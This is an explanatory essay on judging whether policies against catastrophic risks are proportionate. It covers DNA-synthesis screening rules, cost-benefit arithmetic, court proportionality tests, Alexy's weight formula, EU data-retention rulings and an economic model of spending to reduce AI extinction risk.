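# Proportionality of catastrophic-risk policies: weighing protection against civil liberties and innovation

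## What makes a protective policy proportionate or excessive?

Governments, and sometimes companies, restrict what people may do to lower the chance of a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, a mass-casualty attack or a disaster caused by advanced AI. These restrictions take money and slow research, and many require people to give up some privacy or freedom. A protective measure is proportionate when it reduces a risk enough and does no more harm than that protection justifies. Lawyers, economists and philosophers judge this in different ways.

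A legal duty to screen synthetic DNA is one example of a protective policy. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers to develop medicines, vaccines and crops, but the same suppliers could unknowingly serve someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. To screen an order, the supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and establishes who the buyer is. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes both checks compulsory for part of the American market. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a briefing from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides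 (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill still before Congress, would have the Secretary of Commerce write security rules for DNA synthesis. NTI wants the final law to bind every supplier. The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) has a similar reach. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal would require sellers to assess each buyer's "legitimate need" and refuse suspicious transactions. What would make such a duty, covering every order and every buyer, excessive or insufficient?

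### The basic comparison

Let *p* be the probability that the catastrophe happens within a year if nobody adopts the measure. Let *r* be the share of that probability which the measure removes, so that the remaining probability is *p* × (1 − *r*). Let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens. The expected benefit of the measure is then *p* × *r* × *L*. On the other side stand four kinds of cost: money, lost innovation, lost liberty (including privacy), and any new risk that the measure itself creates. The measure is worth having, on this reckoning, if

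*p* × *r* × *L* > money + lost innovation + lost liberty + new risk

with everything in the same unit and over the same period.

In a hypothetical country with invented numbers, the chance that somebody starts a pandemic with purchased DNA is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the pandemic would cost the country €5 trillion. A duty to screen every DNA order removes 20% of that chance, so its expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.2 × €5 trillion, or €1 billion a year. Suppliers and buyers spend €200 million a year on software, staff and paperwork, and delayed or abandoned research costs €300 million. The country values the loss of privacy at €100 million and the risk that somebody steals the records of who works with which pathogen at €50 million. The costs total €650 million, so the benefit exceeds them by €350 million. If either the chance of a pandemic or the share of it that screening removes were half as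 large, the benefit would fall to €500 million, which is less than the costs.

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares a voluntary code, a condition attached to EU research grants, and a mandatory duty. Its model starts from a 1% yearly chance of a biological event on the scale of COVID-19, which would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. The mandatory duty stops 35% of attacks in the model, and RAND estimates its benefit at €4.1 billion. Simply multiplying the 1% chance by the 35% reduction and a loss of €20 trillion would give €70 billion a year. RAND's estimate is lower because most events in the 1% would not begin with an order placed in the EU, and the researchers also multiply by the chance that one would. The probability *p* and the effectiveness *r* have to refer to the same event. Much of the exaggeration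 in arguments about catastrophic risk comes from pairing the probability of a broad danger with the effectiveness of a measure against a narrow one.

Whether a policy is proportionate also depends on how much protection already exists. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for mandatory screening, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Most of the protection that screening offers therefore already exists, and a new law should be credited only with what it adds. That may still be well over a fifth of the protection, since buyers with something to hide will look for sellers who don't screen.

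RAND estimates that the mandatory duty would cost an average of €660 million a year over ten years. The largest item, €310 million, comes from research that is delayed, changed, abandoned or moved abroad. Compliance staff in the industry estimate that suppliers would flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders. Suppliers would release nearly all of these after review. RAND also expects orders in the EU to fall by 0.6%. Some of the scientists behind those lost orders would abandon or move their projects, some would make the DNA themselves, and some would buy from illicit sellers who do not screen. Those illicit purchases are a small example of a new risk created by the measure.

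RAND's study does not count lost privacy in its estimate of net benefit. A scientist who must explain a purchase to a company, and whose orders stay on file for years, loses some privacy even if the DNA arrives on time. The average net benefit is €3.5 billion a year (the €4.6 billion in the study's headline is for 2036 alone), so the loss of privacy would have to be valued at that much or more to cancel it out. Uncertainty about the danger itself is a greater weakness, since the 90% interval for the net benefit runs from minus €400 million to €14 billion. It is also relevant that Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, commissioned the study.

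### Worth it, milder, permissible

People who call a measure disproportionate may mean that its burdens outweigh its benefits, that a milder measure would work as well, or that the state must not do such a thing, whatever the benefit. Comparing burdens with benefits addresses the first complaint. The three complaints need different evidence, and a measure can be open to one but not the others.

The screening duty could pass the comparison and still be harsher than it needs to be. Hovde and colleagues propose exempting laboratories already registered to work with dangerous pathogens from repeated checks. RAND's model supports the idea indirectly, because it assumes that screening does nothing to reduce the risk from approved laboratories, which may obtain the pathogens anyway. If that is right, a duty without the exemption burdens these laboratories for almost no protection. The assumption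 is not quite right if an impostor can order in a registered laboratory's name, so suppliers would still have to verify identity. A clear standard could also lighten the burden without letting more orders through, since nearly all the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough.

A policy can also be necessary but excessive. A law might require a trained biologist to read every order by hand. If this caught sequences that software misses, and no milder measure caught as many, the requirement would be necessary for that level of protection. But the salaries and delays might far exceed the value of the few extra sequences caught.

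Some policies are impermissible however large their benefits. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, the philosopher Birch (2024) considers permissibility first when he judges a precaution. Many rights, such as privacy and freedom of movement, are qualified, which means the state may restrict them by a proportionate measure. A few are absolute, including freedom from torture and from medical experiments without consent. If a government infected prisoners against their will to test a vaccine sooner, it might save a great many lives, and the basic comparison could strongly favour doing so. Birch would rule the option out before anyone made that comparison. He would also let a panel of citizens reject a lawful measure on moral grounds. For example, a panel might reject compulsory vaccination even if experts thought it proportionate. DNA screening does not raise the problem of absolute rights,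 since it affects only qualified ones.

### Judging the extra step, and doing too little

A strict measure can be worth its total cost while its strictest part is not. Suppose the imaginary country could limit the duty to publicly funded laboratories. This narrow duty removes 12% of the risk and costs €150 million a year. (These numbers are invented as well.)

| € million a year, invented | Narrow duty | Full duty | What the extra step adds |
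|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total cost | 150 | 650 | 500 |
| Net benefit | 450 | 350 | −100 |

Extending the narrow duty to the full one would cost another €500 million and bring only €400 million in added benefits, so the country should stop at the narrow duty unless it can find a cheaper way to cover the rest. Anyone who compared the full duty only with doing nothing would adopt it, because its total benefits exceed its total costs.

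In the European estimates, unlike the invented case, the extra step is worth its cost. Going from the grant condition to the mandatory duty raises the average yearly cost from €140 million to €660 million, and the benefit from €920 million to €4.1 billion. That is about €520 million more in cost for some €3.2 billion more in benefit. The two cases differ in how protection grows with coverage. An attacker needs only one willing seller, so screening by half the market may give much less than half the protection, and closing the last gaps may be worth more than closing the first. In a field guide to DNA security, IFP estimates that screening meaningfully reduces risk once roughly 80% of commercial providers do it. Where protection grows in this way, a half-measure can be the worst value for money. Where the easiest gains come first, as in the table, restraint is the better policy. Much of the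 disagreement over how far to go with a given measure is about which of these two patterns holds.

Too little protection can therefore be disproportionate as well. Under what Birch calls adequacy, a response should reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if no permissible option can do that, reduce it as much as any permissible option can. The voluntary code in RAND's model does well when costs are compared with benefits, since it costs €38 million a year and brings €180 million, but it stops only 1% of attacks. By Birch's standard, it would be inadequate if the remaining risk is unacceptable and a mandatory duty is permissible and available.

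Critics have raised a similar worry about the new American policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a news report for Chinese readers, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder, but points out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 base pairs from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that DNA can be altered without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy covers only new synthesis machines, not the many already in laboratories. If these gaps are wide, *r* is small and honest laboratories bear the burden for little gain. That is a reason to close the gaps or drop the rule, but it doesn't settle which. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which also help against natural pandemics and don't restrict anyone's purchases.

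A policy is excessive when it adds restrictions to a package that already does enough. Birch illustrates this with the EU's 2018 decision to ban three neonicotinoid pesticides credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies. The EU could have banned all neonicotinoids, or even all synthetic pesticides, but did not because this seemed excessive for the threat it had identified. It is open to dispute whether banning three was enough, and Birch does not take a side.

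### The size of the catastrophe and the range of measures

A global catastrophe is an event that kills or gravely harms people on a worldwide scale. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential catastrophe is also global, but humanity can recover from some global catastrophes, such as COVID-19. The distinction matters because *L* may be vastly larger when humanity cannot recover. How much larger depends on how much weight we give to people who do not yet exist, and on how far money can express the loss of a life.

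The measures that governments use or consider range from light to extreme. A duty to report suspicious orders places little burden on most people. Identity checks, record-keeping and conditions on public money are somewhat more demanding, and a licence goes further because nobody may act without permission. Bans on a substance or a line of research are stricter still, as are emergency orders that confine people or close borders. In March 2020 Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan shut out foreign nationals and sent returning citizens into hotel quarantine. A month earlier, as Birch recounts, the British government's scientific advisers had called a complete border closure "draconian". The most extreme measure is universal surveillance, which means monitoring everybody closely enough for police to stop a destructive act before it happens.

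Strictness also depends on how widely a policy applies. The pesticide ban was absolute but covered few products, while an identity check is mild but may apply to millions of people who will never do anything dangerous. Whether a measure is easy to undo matters too. A government can reopen a border within days, but a database of everyone's movements may outlast the emergency that justified it.

### Adding up, or passing tests

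Methods for judging such measures fall into two families. The first adds up gains and losses. Its main form is cost-benefit analysis, which puts them all into one unit and weights them by probability. The basic comparison is the simplest version of this analysis. If the probability of the catastrophe is unknown, the analyst can instead calculate how likely it would have to be for the measure to break even.

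The other family requires a measure to pass every test in a sequence. Courts ask in turn whether it has a legitimate aim and whether it is suitable, necessary and balanced. Under Birch's PARC tests, it must be permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. Consistency includes not creating a new threat as serious as the old one.

The families diverge most when the stakes are enormous. If *L* in the invented example is a thousand times larger, to represent something close to extinction, the expected benefit of a 20% cut in the risk becomes €1 trillion a year. A benefit that large would outweigh the costs of almost any restriction, and even those of the experiment on prisoners. In a sequence of tests, the experiment fails at the first step, whatever its benefits. But applying the tests requires judgements that must come from outside them. Somebody has to decide what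 level of risk is acceptable before anyone can assess whether a measure achieves it. Birch would give that decision to randomly chosen citizens, with advice from experts, and would let the citizens use a cost-benefit analysis as evidence. He objects only to letting such an analysis determine policy without examining the values and guessed probabilities in it.

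## How do courts and regulators test proportionality?

A court that reviews a restriction on a qualified right usually applies the proportionality test, which has four steps in a fixed order. The measure must have a legitimate aim, it must contribute to that aim (suitability), there must be no less restrictive measure that would achieve the aim equally well (necessity), and the benefit must justify the burden (balancing). A measure that fails any step is unlawful. Many regulators go through the same steps before they propose a rule.

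### The four steps and a hijacked plane

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied all four steps of the test in a case about hijacked aircraft. In January 2003 an armed man seized a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament authorised the air force to shoot down any plane that someone intended to use to kill people. The court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* voided the power, but the judges found that it would have been proportionate against a plane carrying only the attackers.

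The purpose was to save lives, and the judges thought this important enough to justify killing the attackers. A court first checks that the constitution or treaty accepts the legislature's stated purpose as a ground for limiting the right. States rarely fail this step, and public safety and public health nearly always qualify.

The suitability test was not much harder to pass. The law met it because the court could not rule out that shooting down such a plane would save lives in some case. Laws seldom fail this test because, as the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, almost any measure promotes its aim to some degree. One exception was a rule that required falconers to pass a shooting examination. The state must explain plausibly how a measure works but need not show that the effect is large, so the voluntary DNA-screening code that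 stops 1% of attacks in RAND's model would pass.

To decide whether the power was necessary, the court looked for another measure that would protect people equally well while sparing the attackers. Airport searches and staff screening already existed, but parliament had concluded from experience that they could not give complete protection, and the judges accepted this. A government is more likely to fail this test when there is a working alternative. Germany once banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. As Alexy recounts, the court rejected the ban because a label would have protected shoppers equally well. Courts at this step compare the measure with its alternatives, and the requirement that an alternative work equally well favours the state, because one that is far milder but slightly less effective does not count. A government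 that aims for near-zero risk can therefore justify almost any restriction as necessary.

Such a restriction may still fail at the balancing stage. In the aircraft case, the attackers faced death, but the Federal Constitutional Court gave this burden less weight because they could avoid it at any moment by giving up their plan. The people on the ground usually had no way to escape. The judges found the power acceptable on balance but warned against using it where debris would certainly harm people in a densely populated area.

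The amount of proof courts demand also depends on the field. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, describes three levels of review in German practice. Judges may reject only factual claims that are evidently false, require the claims to be plausible, or examine them intensively. The EU's Court of Justice is lenient with regulators who make complex policy choices. In *Fedesa* (1990), it upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, reasoning that only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure would be unlawful. Canada's Supreme Court puts the burden of proof on the government.

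### How the test spread

The proportionality test began as a limit on the police. Prussia's legal code of 1794 allowed them to take the measures "necessary" for public peace and safety. In 1882 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court used this clause against the Berlin police, who had restricted the height of buildings to preserve the view of a war memorial on the Kreuzberg hill. The court held that the police could avert dangers but had no mandate to preserve the view. In later decisions, courts also considered whether officers had used harsher means than the danger required.

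After the Second World War, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held parliaments to the same standard. In 1958 it annulled a Bavarian rule that limited the number of pharmacies, because Bavaria could protect public health in milder ways. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* traces the court's practice of balancing rights to its *Lüth* decision of the same year. The European Court of Human Rights began using proportionality in the 1970s to help decide whether a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". It leaves national authorities some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation. Canada's Supreme Court followed in 1986 with *R v Oakes*. It struck down a statutory presumption that anybody caught with drugs meant to sell them, because possessing a small amount does not make trafficking likely. In the EU, proportionality binds the legislature and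 regulators as well as the courts, and it applies to the evaluation of advanced AI models.

American courts use different tests. When a law burdens a fundamental right such as religious freedom, they may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that the measure is narrowly tailored. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits of 10 and 25 worshippers in areas with many COVID-19 cases. It accepted that controlling the disease was a compelling interest, but observed that the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building. Strict scrutiny's two requirements roughly match legitimate aim and necessity, but there is no separate balancing step. In principle, a court could therefore uphold a rule that severely restricts liberty and adds very little protection, as long as no milder rule would protect people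 equally well. Most economic regulation faces a much weaker test, so an American court would probably uphold a costly screening duty without weighing its benefits against its burdens, as a German court would.

### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing is the step that critics most often call arbitrary. Alexy has tried to show that it has a rational structure, and he expresses this as a formula:

*C* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

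The top line describes the right that the measure restricts. *I*₁ is the intensity of the restriction, *W*₁ is the abstract weight of the right (its importance apart from the particular case), and *R*₁ is the reliability of the factual claims about the restriction. The bottom line describes the aim. *I*₂ is the damage to that aim if the state does not act, *W*₂ is the aim's abstract weight, and *R*₂ is the reliability of the claim that the measure would help.

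Intensity and abstract weight can each be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 for a certain claim, 1/2 for a plausible one and 1/4 for one that is merely not evidently false. If *C* is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the aim prevails. If it is exactly 1, the two are tied, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

The grades come from legal argument. Health warnings on cigarette packets, for example, restrict the tobacco trade lightly, while a total ban on tobacco would restrict it seriously. In another case, a lower court awarded damages to a paraplegic reserve officer whom the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious restriction of free speech. It found the first insult moderate at most, because the magazine had given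 many people joke birth names, so damages for it were disproportionate. It found the second seriously humiliating and allowed damages for it.

Suppose a law requires everybody who buys synthetic DNA to prove their identity and purpose. One might grade the loss of privacy as moderate (2), the abstract weight of the right to privacy as moderate (2), and the restriction as certain (1), which gives a numerator of 4. An engineered pandemic would be serious (4) for the right to life, which has the highest abstract weight (4). If it is plausible (1/2) that the checks would help prevent one, the denominator is 8, so *C* is 1/2 and the law is proportionate. If that claim is only "not evidently false" (1/4), the denominator falls to 4 and the result is a stalemate.

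The table repeats the calculation for two harsher measures, weighed against the same danger. The grades are illustrative, and a lawyer could dispute any of them.

| Measure | Top line | *C* if the claim is certain | *C* if plausible | *C* if not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for DNA buyers | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Constant surveillance of everybody | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
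| Deliberately killing innocent people | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The formula can also be used to work out from a ruling how severe the court considered a restriction. When the Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it called the legislature's factual assumptions merely "maintainable", which corresponds to 1/2. With equal abstract weights, the denominator could be no higher than 4 × 1/2, or 2. Alexy infers that the court cannot have regarded the ban as more than a moderate restriction of liberty.

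### Catastrophes on a three-step scale

Alexy's scale works badly when dangers differ enormously in probability, because uncertainty can reduce the state's claim at most fourfold, from 1 to 1/4. Suppose one catastrophe has a 1-in-10 chance of happening and an equally bad one has a 1-in-a-million chance. In the basic comparison, removing the same share of the risk is worth 100,000 times as much in the first case. On Alexy's scale, it is worth at most four times as much, and may be worth no more at all, because the scale accounts for how reliable the evidence is, not how probable the harm is. For example, astronomers may know very reliably that the yearly chance of a devastating asteroid impact is tiny, and a claim based on that knowledge would still get the full 1.

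A defender of the formula could include probability in the intensity grade, arguing that a remote chance of death is only a light injury to the right to life. This would multiply the greatest possible difference by four, to sixteen. The formula also limits how much the size of the harm can count. A bomb that kills a hundred people is already serious, which scores 4, and a pandemic that kills billions can score no higher.

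Alexy allows finer grading. He divides each of the three steps into three, which gives nine steps with values from 1 to 256, and he thinks reliability could have more steps too. Even a factor of 256 is far less than 100,000. He would not divide the scale much further, because judges have to justify each grade in words and nobody can explain what a "seriously slightly moderate" restriction is. He intends the numbers to illustrate the structure of legal argument and does not expect courts to calculate with them.

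The ceilings do help protect rights. In the basic comparison, the prospect of extinction outweighs almost everything. With the ceilings, a government that invokes extinction gets the same 4 as one that invokes a bomb, and it must still show that its claims are reliable. But the protection is incomplete, because in the table even the deliberate killing of innocent people ends in a stalemate if the danger is certain, and a stalemate leaves the legislature free to act.

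Some critics of the formula accept balancing itself. *Una vez más*, an article on Alexy's mathematics, objects that the formula turns the rules behind it, which only limit discretion, into rules about which side must win. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory does not fit the decisions in which the German court strikes down laws. If so, the trouble with catastrophes lies more in his theory than in what judges do. Judges who reason in words still need a way to treat a remote danger differently from a likely one, and the words "serious" and "plausible" do not make that distinction.

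### Rights that nobody may weigh

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not balance competing interests when considering hijacked planes with passengers and crew on board. German law allows limits on the right to life, but human dignity is absolute, and the court held that the state violates dignity when it kills innocent people to save others, because it treats them as objects.

The judges held that the passengers' dignity did not depend on how long they had left to live, even if they would die within minutes anyway. They added that nobody on the ground could be sure of the outcome. A pilots' association had told them that the hijackers' intentions would often remain guesswork until the end. The judges also called it a fiction that people who board a plane consent to the risk of their own air force shooting them down. The duty to protect the people on the ground could not justify the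 killing either, because the state may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

The court left open whether a person might have to give up their life to repel an attack that would destroy the state and society as a whole. It did not need to decide, because the Aviation Security Act dealt with lesser dangers. An existential catastrophe would raise that open question. The judgment also held that the armed forces could not use military weapons in operations under the Act. In 2012 the court relaxed that ban for disasters of catastrophic scale, but it did not revise what it had said about dignity.

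The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman treatment absolutely. In 2002 German police threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to make him reveal where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy, who they hoped was still alive. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010) that the threat was inhuman treatment and that the wish to save the child could not excuse it.

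### Watching everybody: data retention and bulk interception

Most measures against catastrophe restrict qualified rights, and privacy is the one European courts have examined most. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. They had to keep these records for between six months and two years so that the police could use them against serious crime. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) declared the directive invalid.

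The court agreed that the records help investigators, so the directive was suitable, but it failed on necessity. According to *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), it failed because it applied to everybody, with no link to a suspect, place or period. It also set no adequate conditions for access by the authorities and did not adjust the storage time to the kind of data.

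In 2016 the court extended this reasoning to national laws, and in 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it ranked the aims that a state may pursue. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, a state may order companies to keep everybody's traffic and location records only to counter a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review. To fight serious crime, it may order targeted retention, limited for example to certain people or areas. To fight ordinary crime, it may order companies to keep basic identity data. The court reaffirmed these limits in April 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention*. That case concerned Graham Dwyer, who had been sentenced to life imprisonment for murder in Ireland and was challenging the phone records that prosecutors had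 used against him.

The latest ruling in this line of cases, from April 2024, is more permissive. The court allowed states to have companies keep all IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), even to fight ordinary crime, if a "genuinely watertight" separation from other data prevents anyone from piecing together a person's private life. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, would extend this reasoning to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (3 September 2026). He still considers the Belgian law at issue disproportionate because it does not keep the categories of data separate and lets companies decide what to store and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

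Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who campaign against data retention, point out in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* that under the existing rules France and Denmark have kept their national-security retention going for so long that it is in effect permanent, and that Belgium chose its "targeted" areas so broadly that they cover almost the entire country. Governments complain that the court's alternatives do not work. Estonia, for example, calls targeted retention technically impractical, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) in *Towards new EU data retention rules*. Digital-rights groups reply that there is too little evidence that retention helps investigators much, and that less intrusive methods would work equally well. The European Commission is now assessing whether to propose a new law. Targeting is hard to rely on for preventing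 catastrophes because it requires some idea of where the danger lies, and a person planning an engineered pandemic may have given the police no reason for suspicion.

The Strasbourg court has been readier to accept surveillance without suspicion. *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) concerned GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, which tapped internet cables and searched the traffic for items of interest. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to privacy and that states have wide latitude in deciding whether they need it. But it required end-to-end safeguards. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent supervisors must be able to review what they did.

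Britain lost because a minister rather than an independent body issued the warrants, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts needed no prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person. The government could fix all three defects without intercepting any less. The decision therefore regulates how a state conducts mass interception far more strictly than how much it intercepts.

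### Emergencies

When an emergency threatens "the life of the nation", the European Convention and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allow a state to derogate, which means formally suspending some of its human-rights obligations for a time. The state must announce the derogation, and each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. Some rights, including freedom from torture and slavery, cannot be suspended.

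Courts can still review what a government does under a derogation. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain derogated to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention disproportionate, because the government had not found it necessary to lock up some British citizens who posed the same threat. The judges largely deferred to the government on whether an emergency existed, but they strictly reviewed whether the detention was proportionate to it.

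The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, explain how to read the limits in the UN Covenant. They do not bind states, but public-health lawyers rely on them widely. Under the principles, ordinary restrictions must have a basis in law, meet a pressing public need and use the least restrictive means, and the state bears the burden of justifying them. Derogations require an actual or imminent danger, not just fear of a potential one. COVID-19 met this standard in the spring of 2020, when about ten European states derogated from the Convention, while Germany, France and Britain relied on ordinary restrictions. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic would not meet it, so a government that wants to reduce such a risk in normal times has to justify its measures under the test for ordinary restrictions.

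### The duty to protect life

States can also violate human rights by doing too little. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take reasonable steps to protect an identified person when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. This rule fits cases such as a death threat reported to the police, but would rarely cover a remote catastrophe.

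A state that permits a dangerous activity must regulate and supervise it before anything goes wrong. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger. The court found Turkey in breach in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, similarly requires states to act on reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies.

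Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, combine these rulings with the precautionary principle and conclude that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their conclusion goes further than the precedents support. In the Istanbul case the mechanism was well understood, and the committee endorsed precaution specifically for environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues also cite the committee's decision on Torres Strait islanders who may lose their homes to the sea within 10 to 15 years, but the committee found no violation of the right to life in that case. The rulings do support a duty to investigate a serious danger and to have some system for regulating it.

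Even where the state has a duty to protect, courts rarely prescribe a particular measure. In 1978 the German Constitutional Court upheld the law under which the state licensed a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The judges reasoned that requiring the legislature to exclude every danger to life would rule out almost any use of technology, and that citizens must bear the risk that remains once experts consider an accident practically impossible. The duty to protect thus sets a minimum for state action and the proportionality test sets a maximum, and the legislature may choose within the broad range between them.

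### Is there a common scale?

Many legal theorists doubt that judges can balance rights against security at all. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), argues that there is no common unit for measuring both sides, and that talk of weights hides the moral judgements that decide the case. Grégoire Webber argues in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009) that if every right is open to balancing, a right no longer settles what the state may do, and judges present a political choice as a technical one.

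The objection applies only to balancing, which requires a court to compare privacy with safety. To test necessity, a court can compare two ways of screening DNA orders by asking which protects better and which intrudes less, without converting privacy into safety.

Alexy replies that courts compare the constitutional importance of privacy and safety, rather than comparing the two directly, and that a rough scale is enough for this. He agrees with Tsakyrakis that moral argument is indispensable, since only a moral argument can show why calling a disabled man a "cripple" is a serious injury. He regards the formula as a way to set out such arguments. *On Apples and Oranges* similarly argues, against Scalia, that rights and public goods have much more in common than length and weight do.

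In *Proportionality* (2012), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, proposes a narrower comparison, in which a court weighs the social importance of a measure's extra benefit over a milder alternative against the social importance of preventing its extra harm. He had applied this test in 2004 to part of the separation barrier in the West Bank. The army's route cut villagers off from more than 3,000 hectares of their land, while an alternative route offered somewhat less security and did far less harm. The army's route passed the necessity step because the alternative was less effective, but it failed at balancing because the small gain in security did not justify the additional harm.

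Critics also need an alternative to balancing, as Petersen observes in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*. A court that stopped after the necessity test would have had to approve the army's route. Fixed rules, such as the ban on torture, work for a few rights but do not determine how long a company should keep a customer's records.

These replies work when one side is clearly weightier, as in the barrier case. With catastrophes, the interests on both sides are often serious, and a rough scale then rates them as equal. Barak's method avoids some ties by comparing only the stricter measure's extra gain with its extra harm. But the court must first know how much safety the stricter measure adds, and the parties usually disagree about that when the catastrophe has never happened.

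## How much is a lower chance of catastrophe worth?

Economists try to put a price on safety by looking at how people already trade it for money. Some workers take dangerous jobs because the pay is higher, and some drivers pay extra for a car with more airbags. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It applies to small changes in risk across many people, so it isn't the amount a person would accept in return for certain death.

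Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies derive the value of a statistical life mainly from wages in risky jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021 but allowed for values from about $7 million to $16.5 million, so the choice of figure alone can more than double the estimated benefit of a safety rule.

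In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the usual $10 million value of a life to a catastrophe. A person who faces a 1% chance of dying in it should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to remove the risk. This is more than a year's US output per head, about $85,000, but it protects the rest of the person's life, perhaps 40 years. If people spread the payment over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per head.

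The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, so a measure that removes a tenth of it is worth $10,000. The $10 million figure may not hold for a risk as large as 1%. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the American judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), points out that in standard theory the value of a life stays constant only for risks below about 1 in 1,000. With larger risks, people's wealth starts to limit what they can pay. Someone who owns $50,000 can't pay $100,000 to remove a risk.

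### How Jones arrives at a share of GDP

Jones asks how much a country should spend to lower the chance that advanced AI kills everybody. His model has one representative person with an income *y*, who divides it between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, meaning any spending that makes extinction less likely. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of some years, and its probability δ(*x*) falls as mitigation rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

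*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β is a discount for the fact that this life lies in the future. The person should keep adding to mitigation until the last dollar brings no more in extra survival than it would have brought in consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this condition becomes

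*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure, so 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. For the value of life, Jones divides $10 million by yearly consumption per person ($56,000) and gets about 180. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP.

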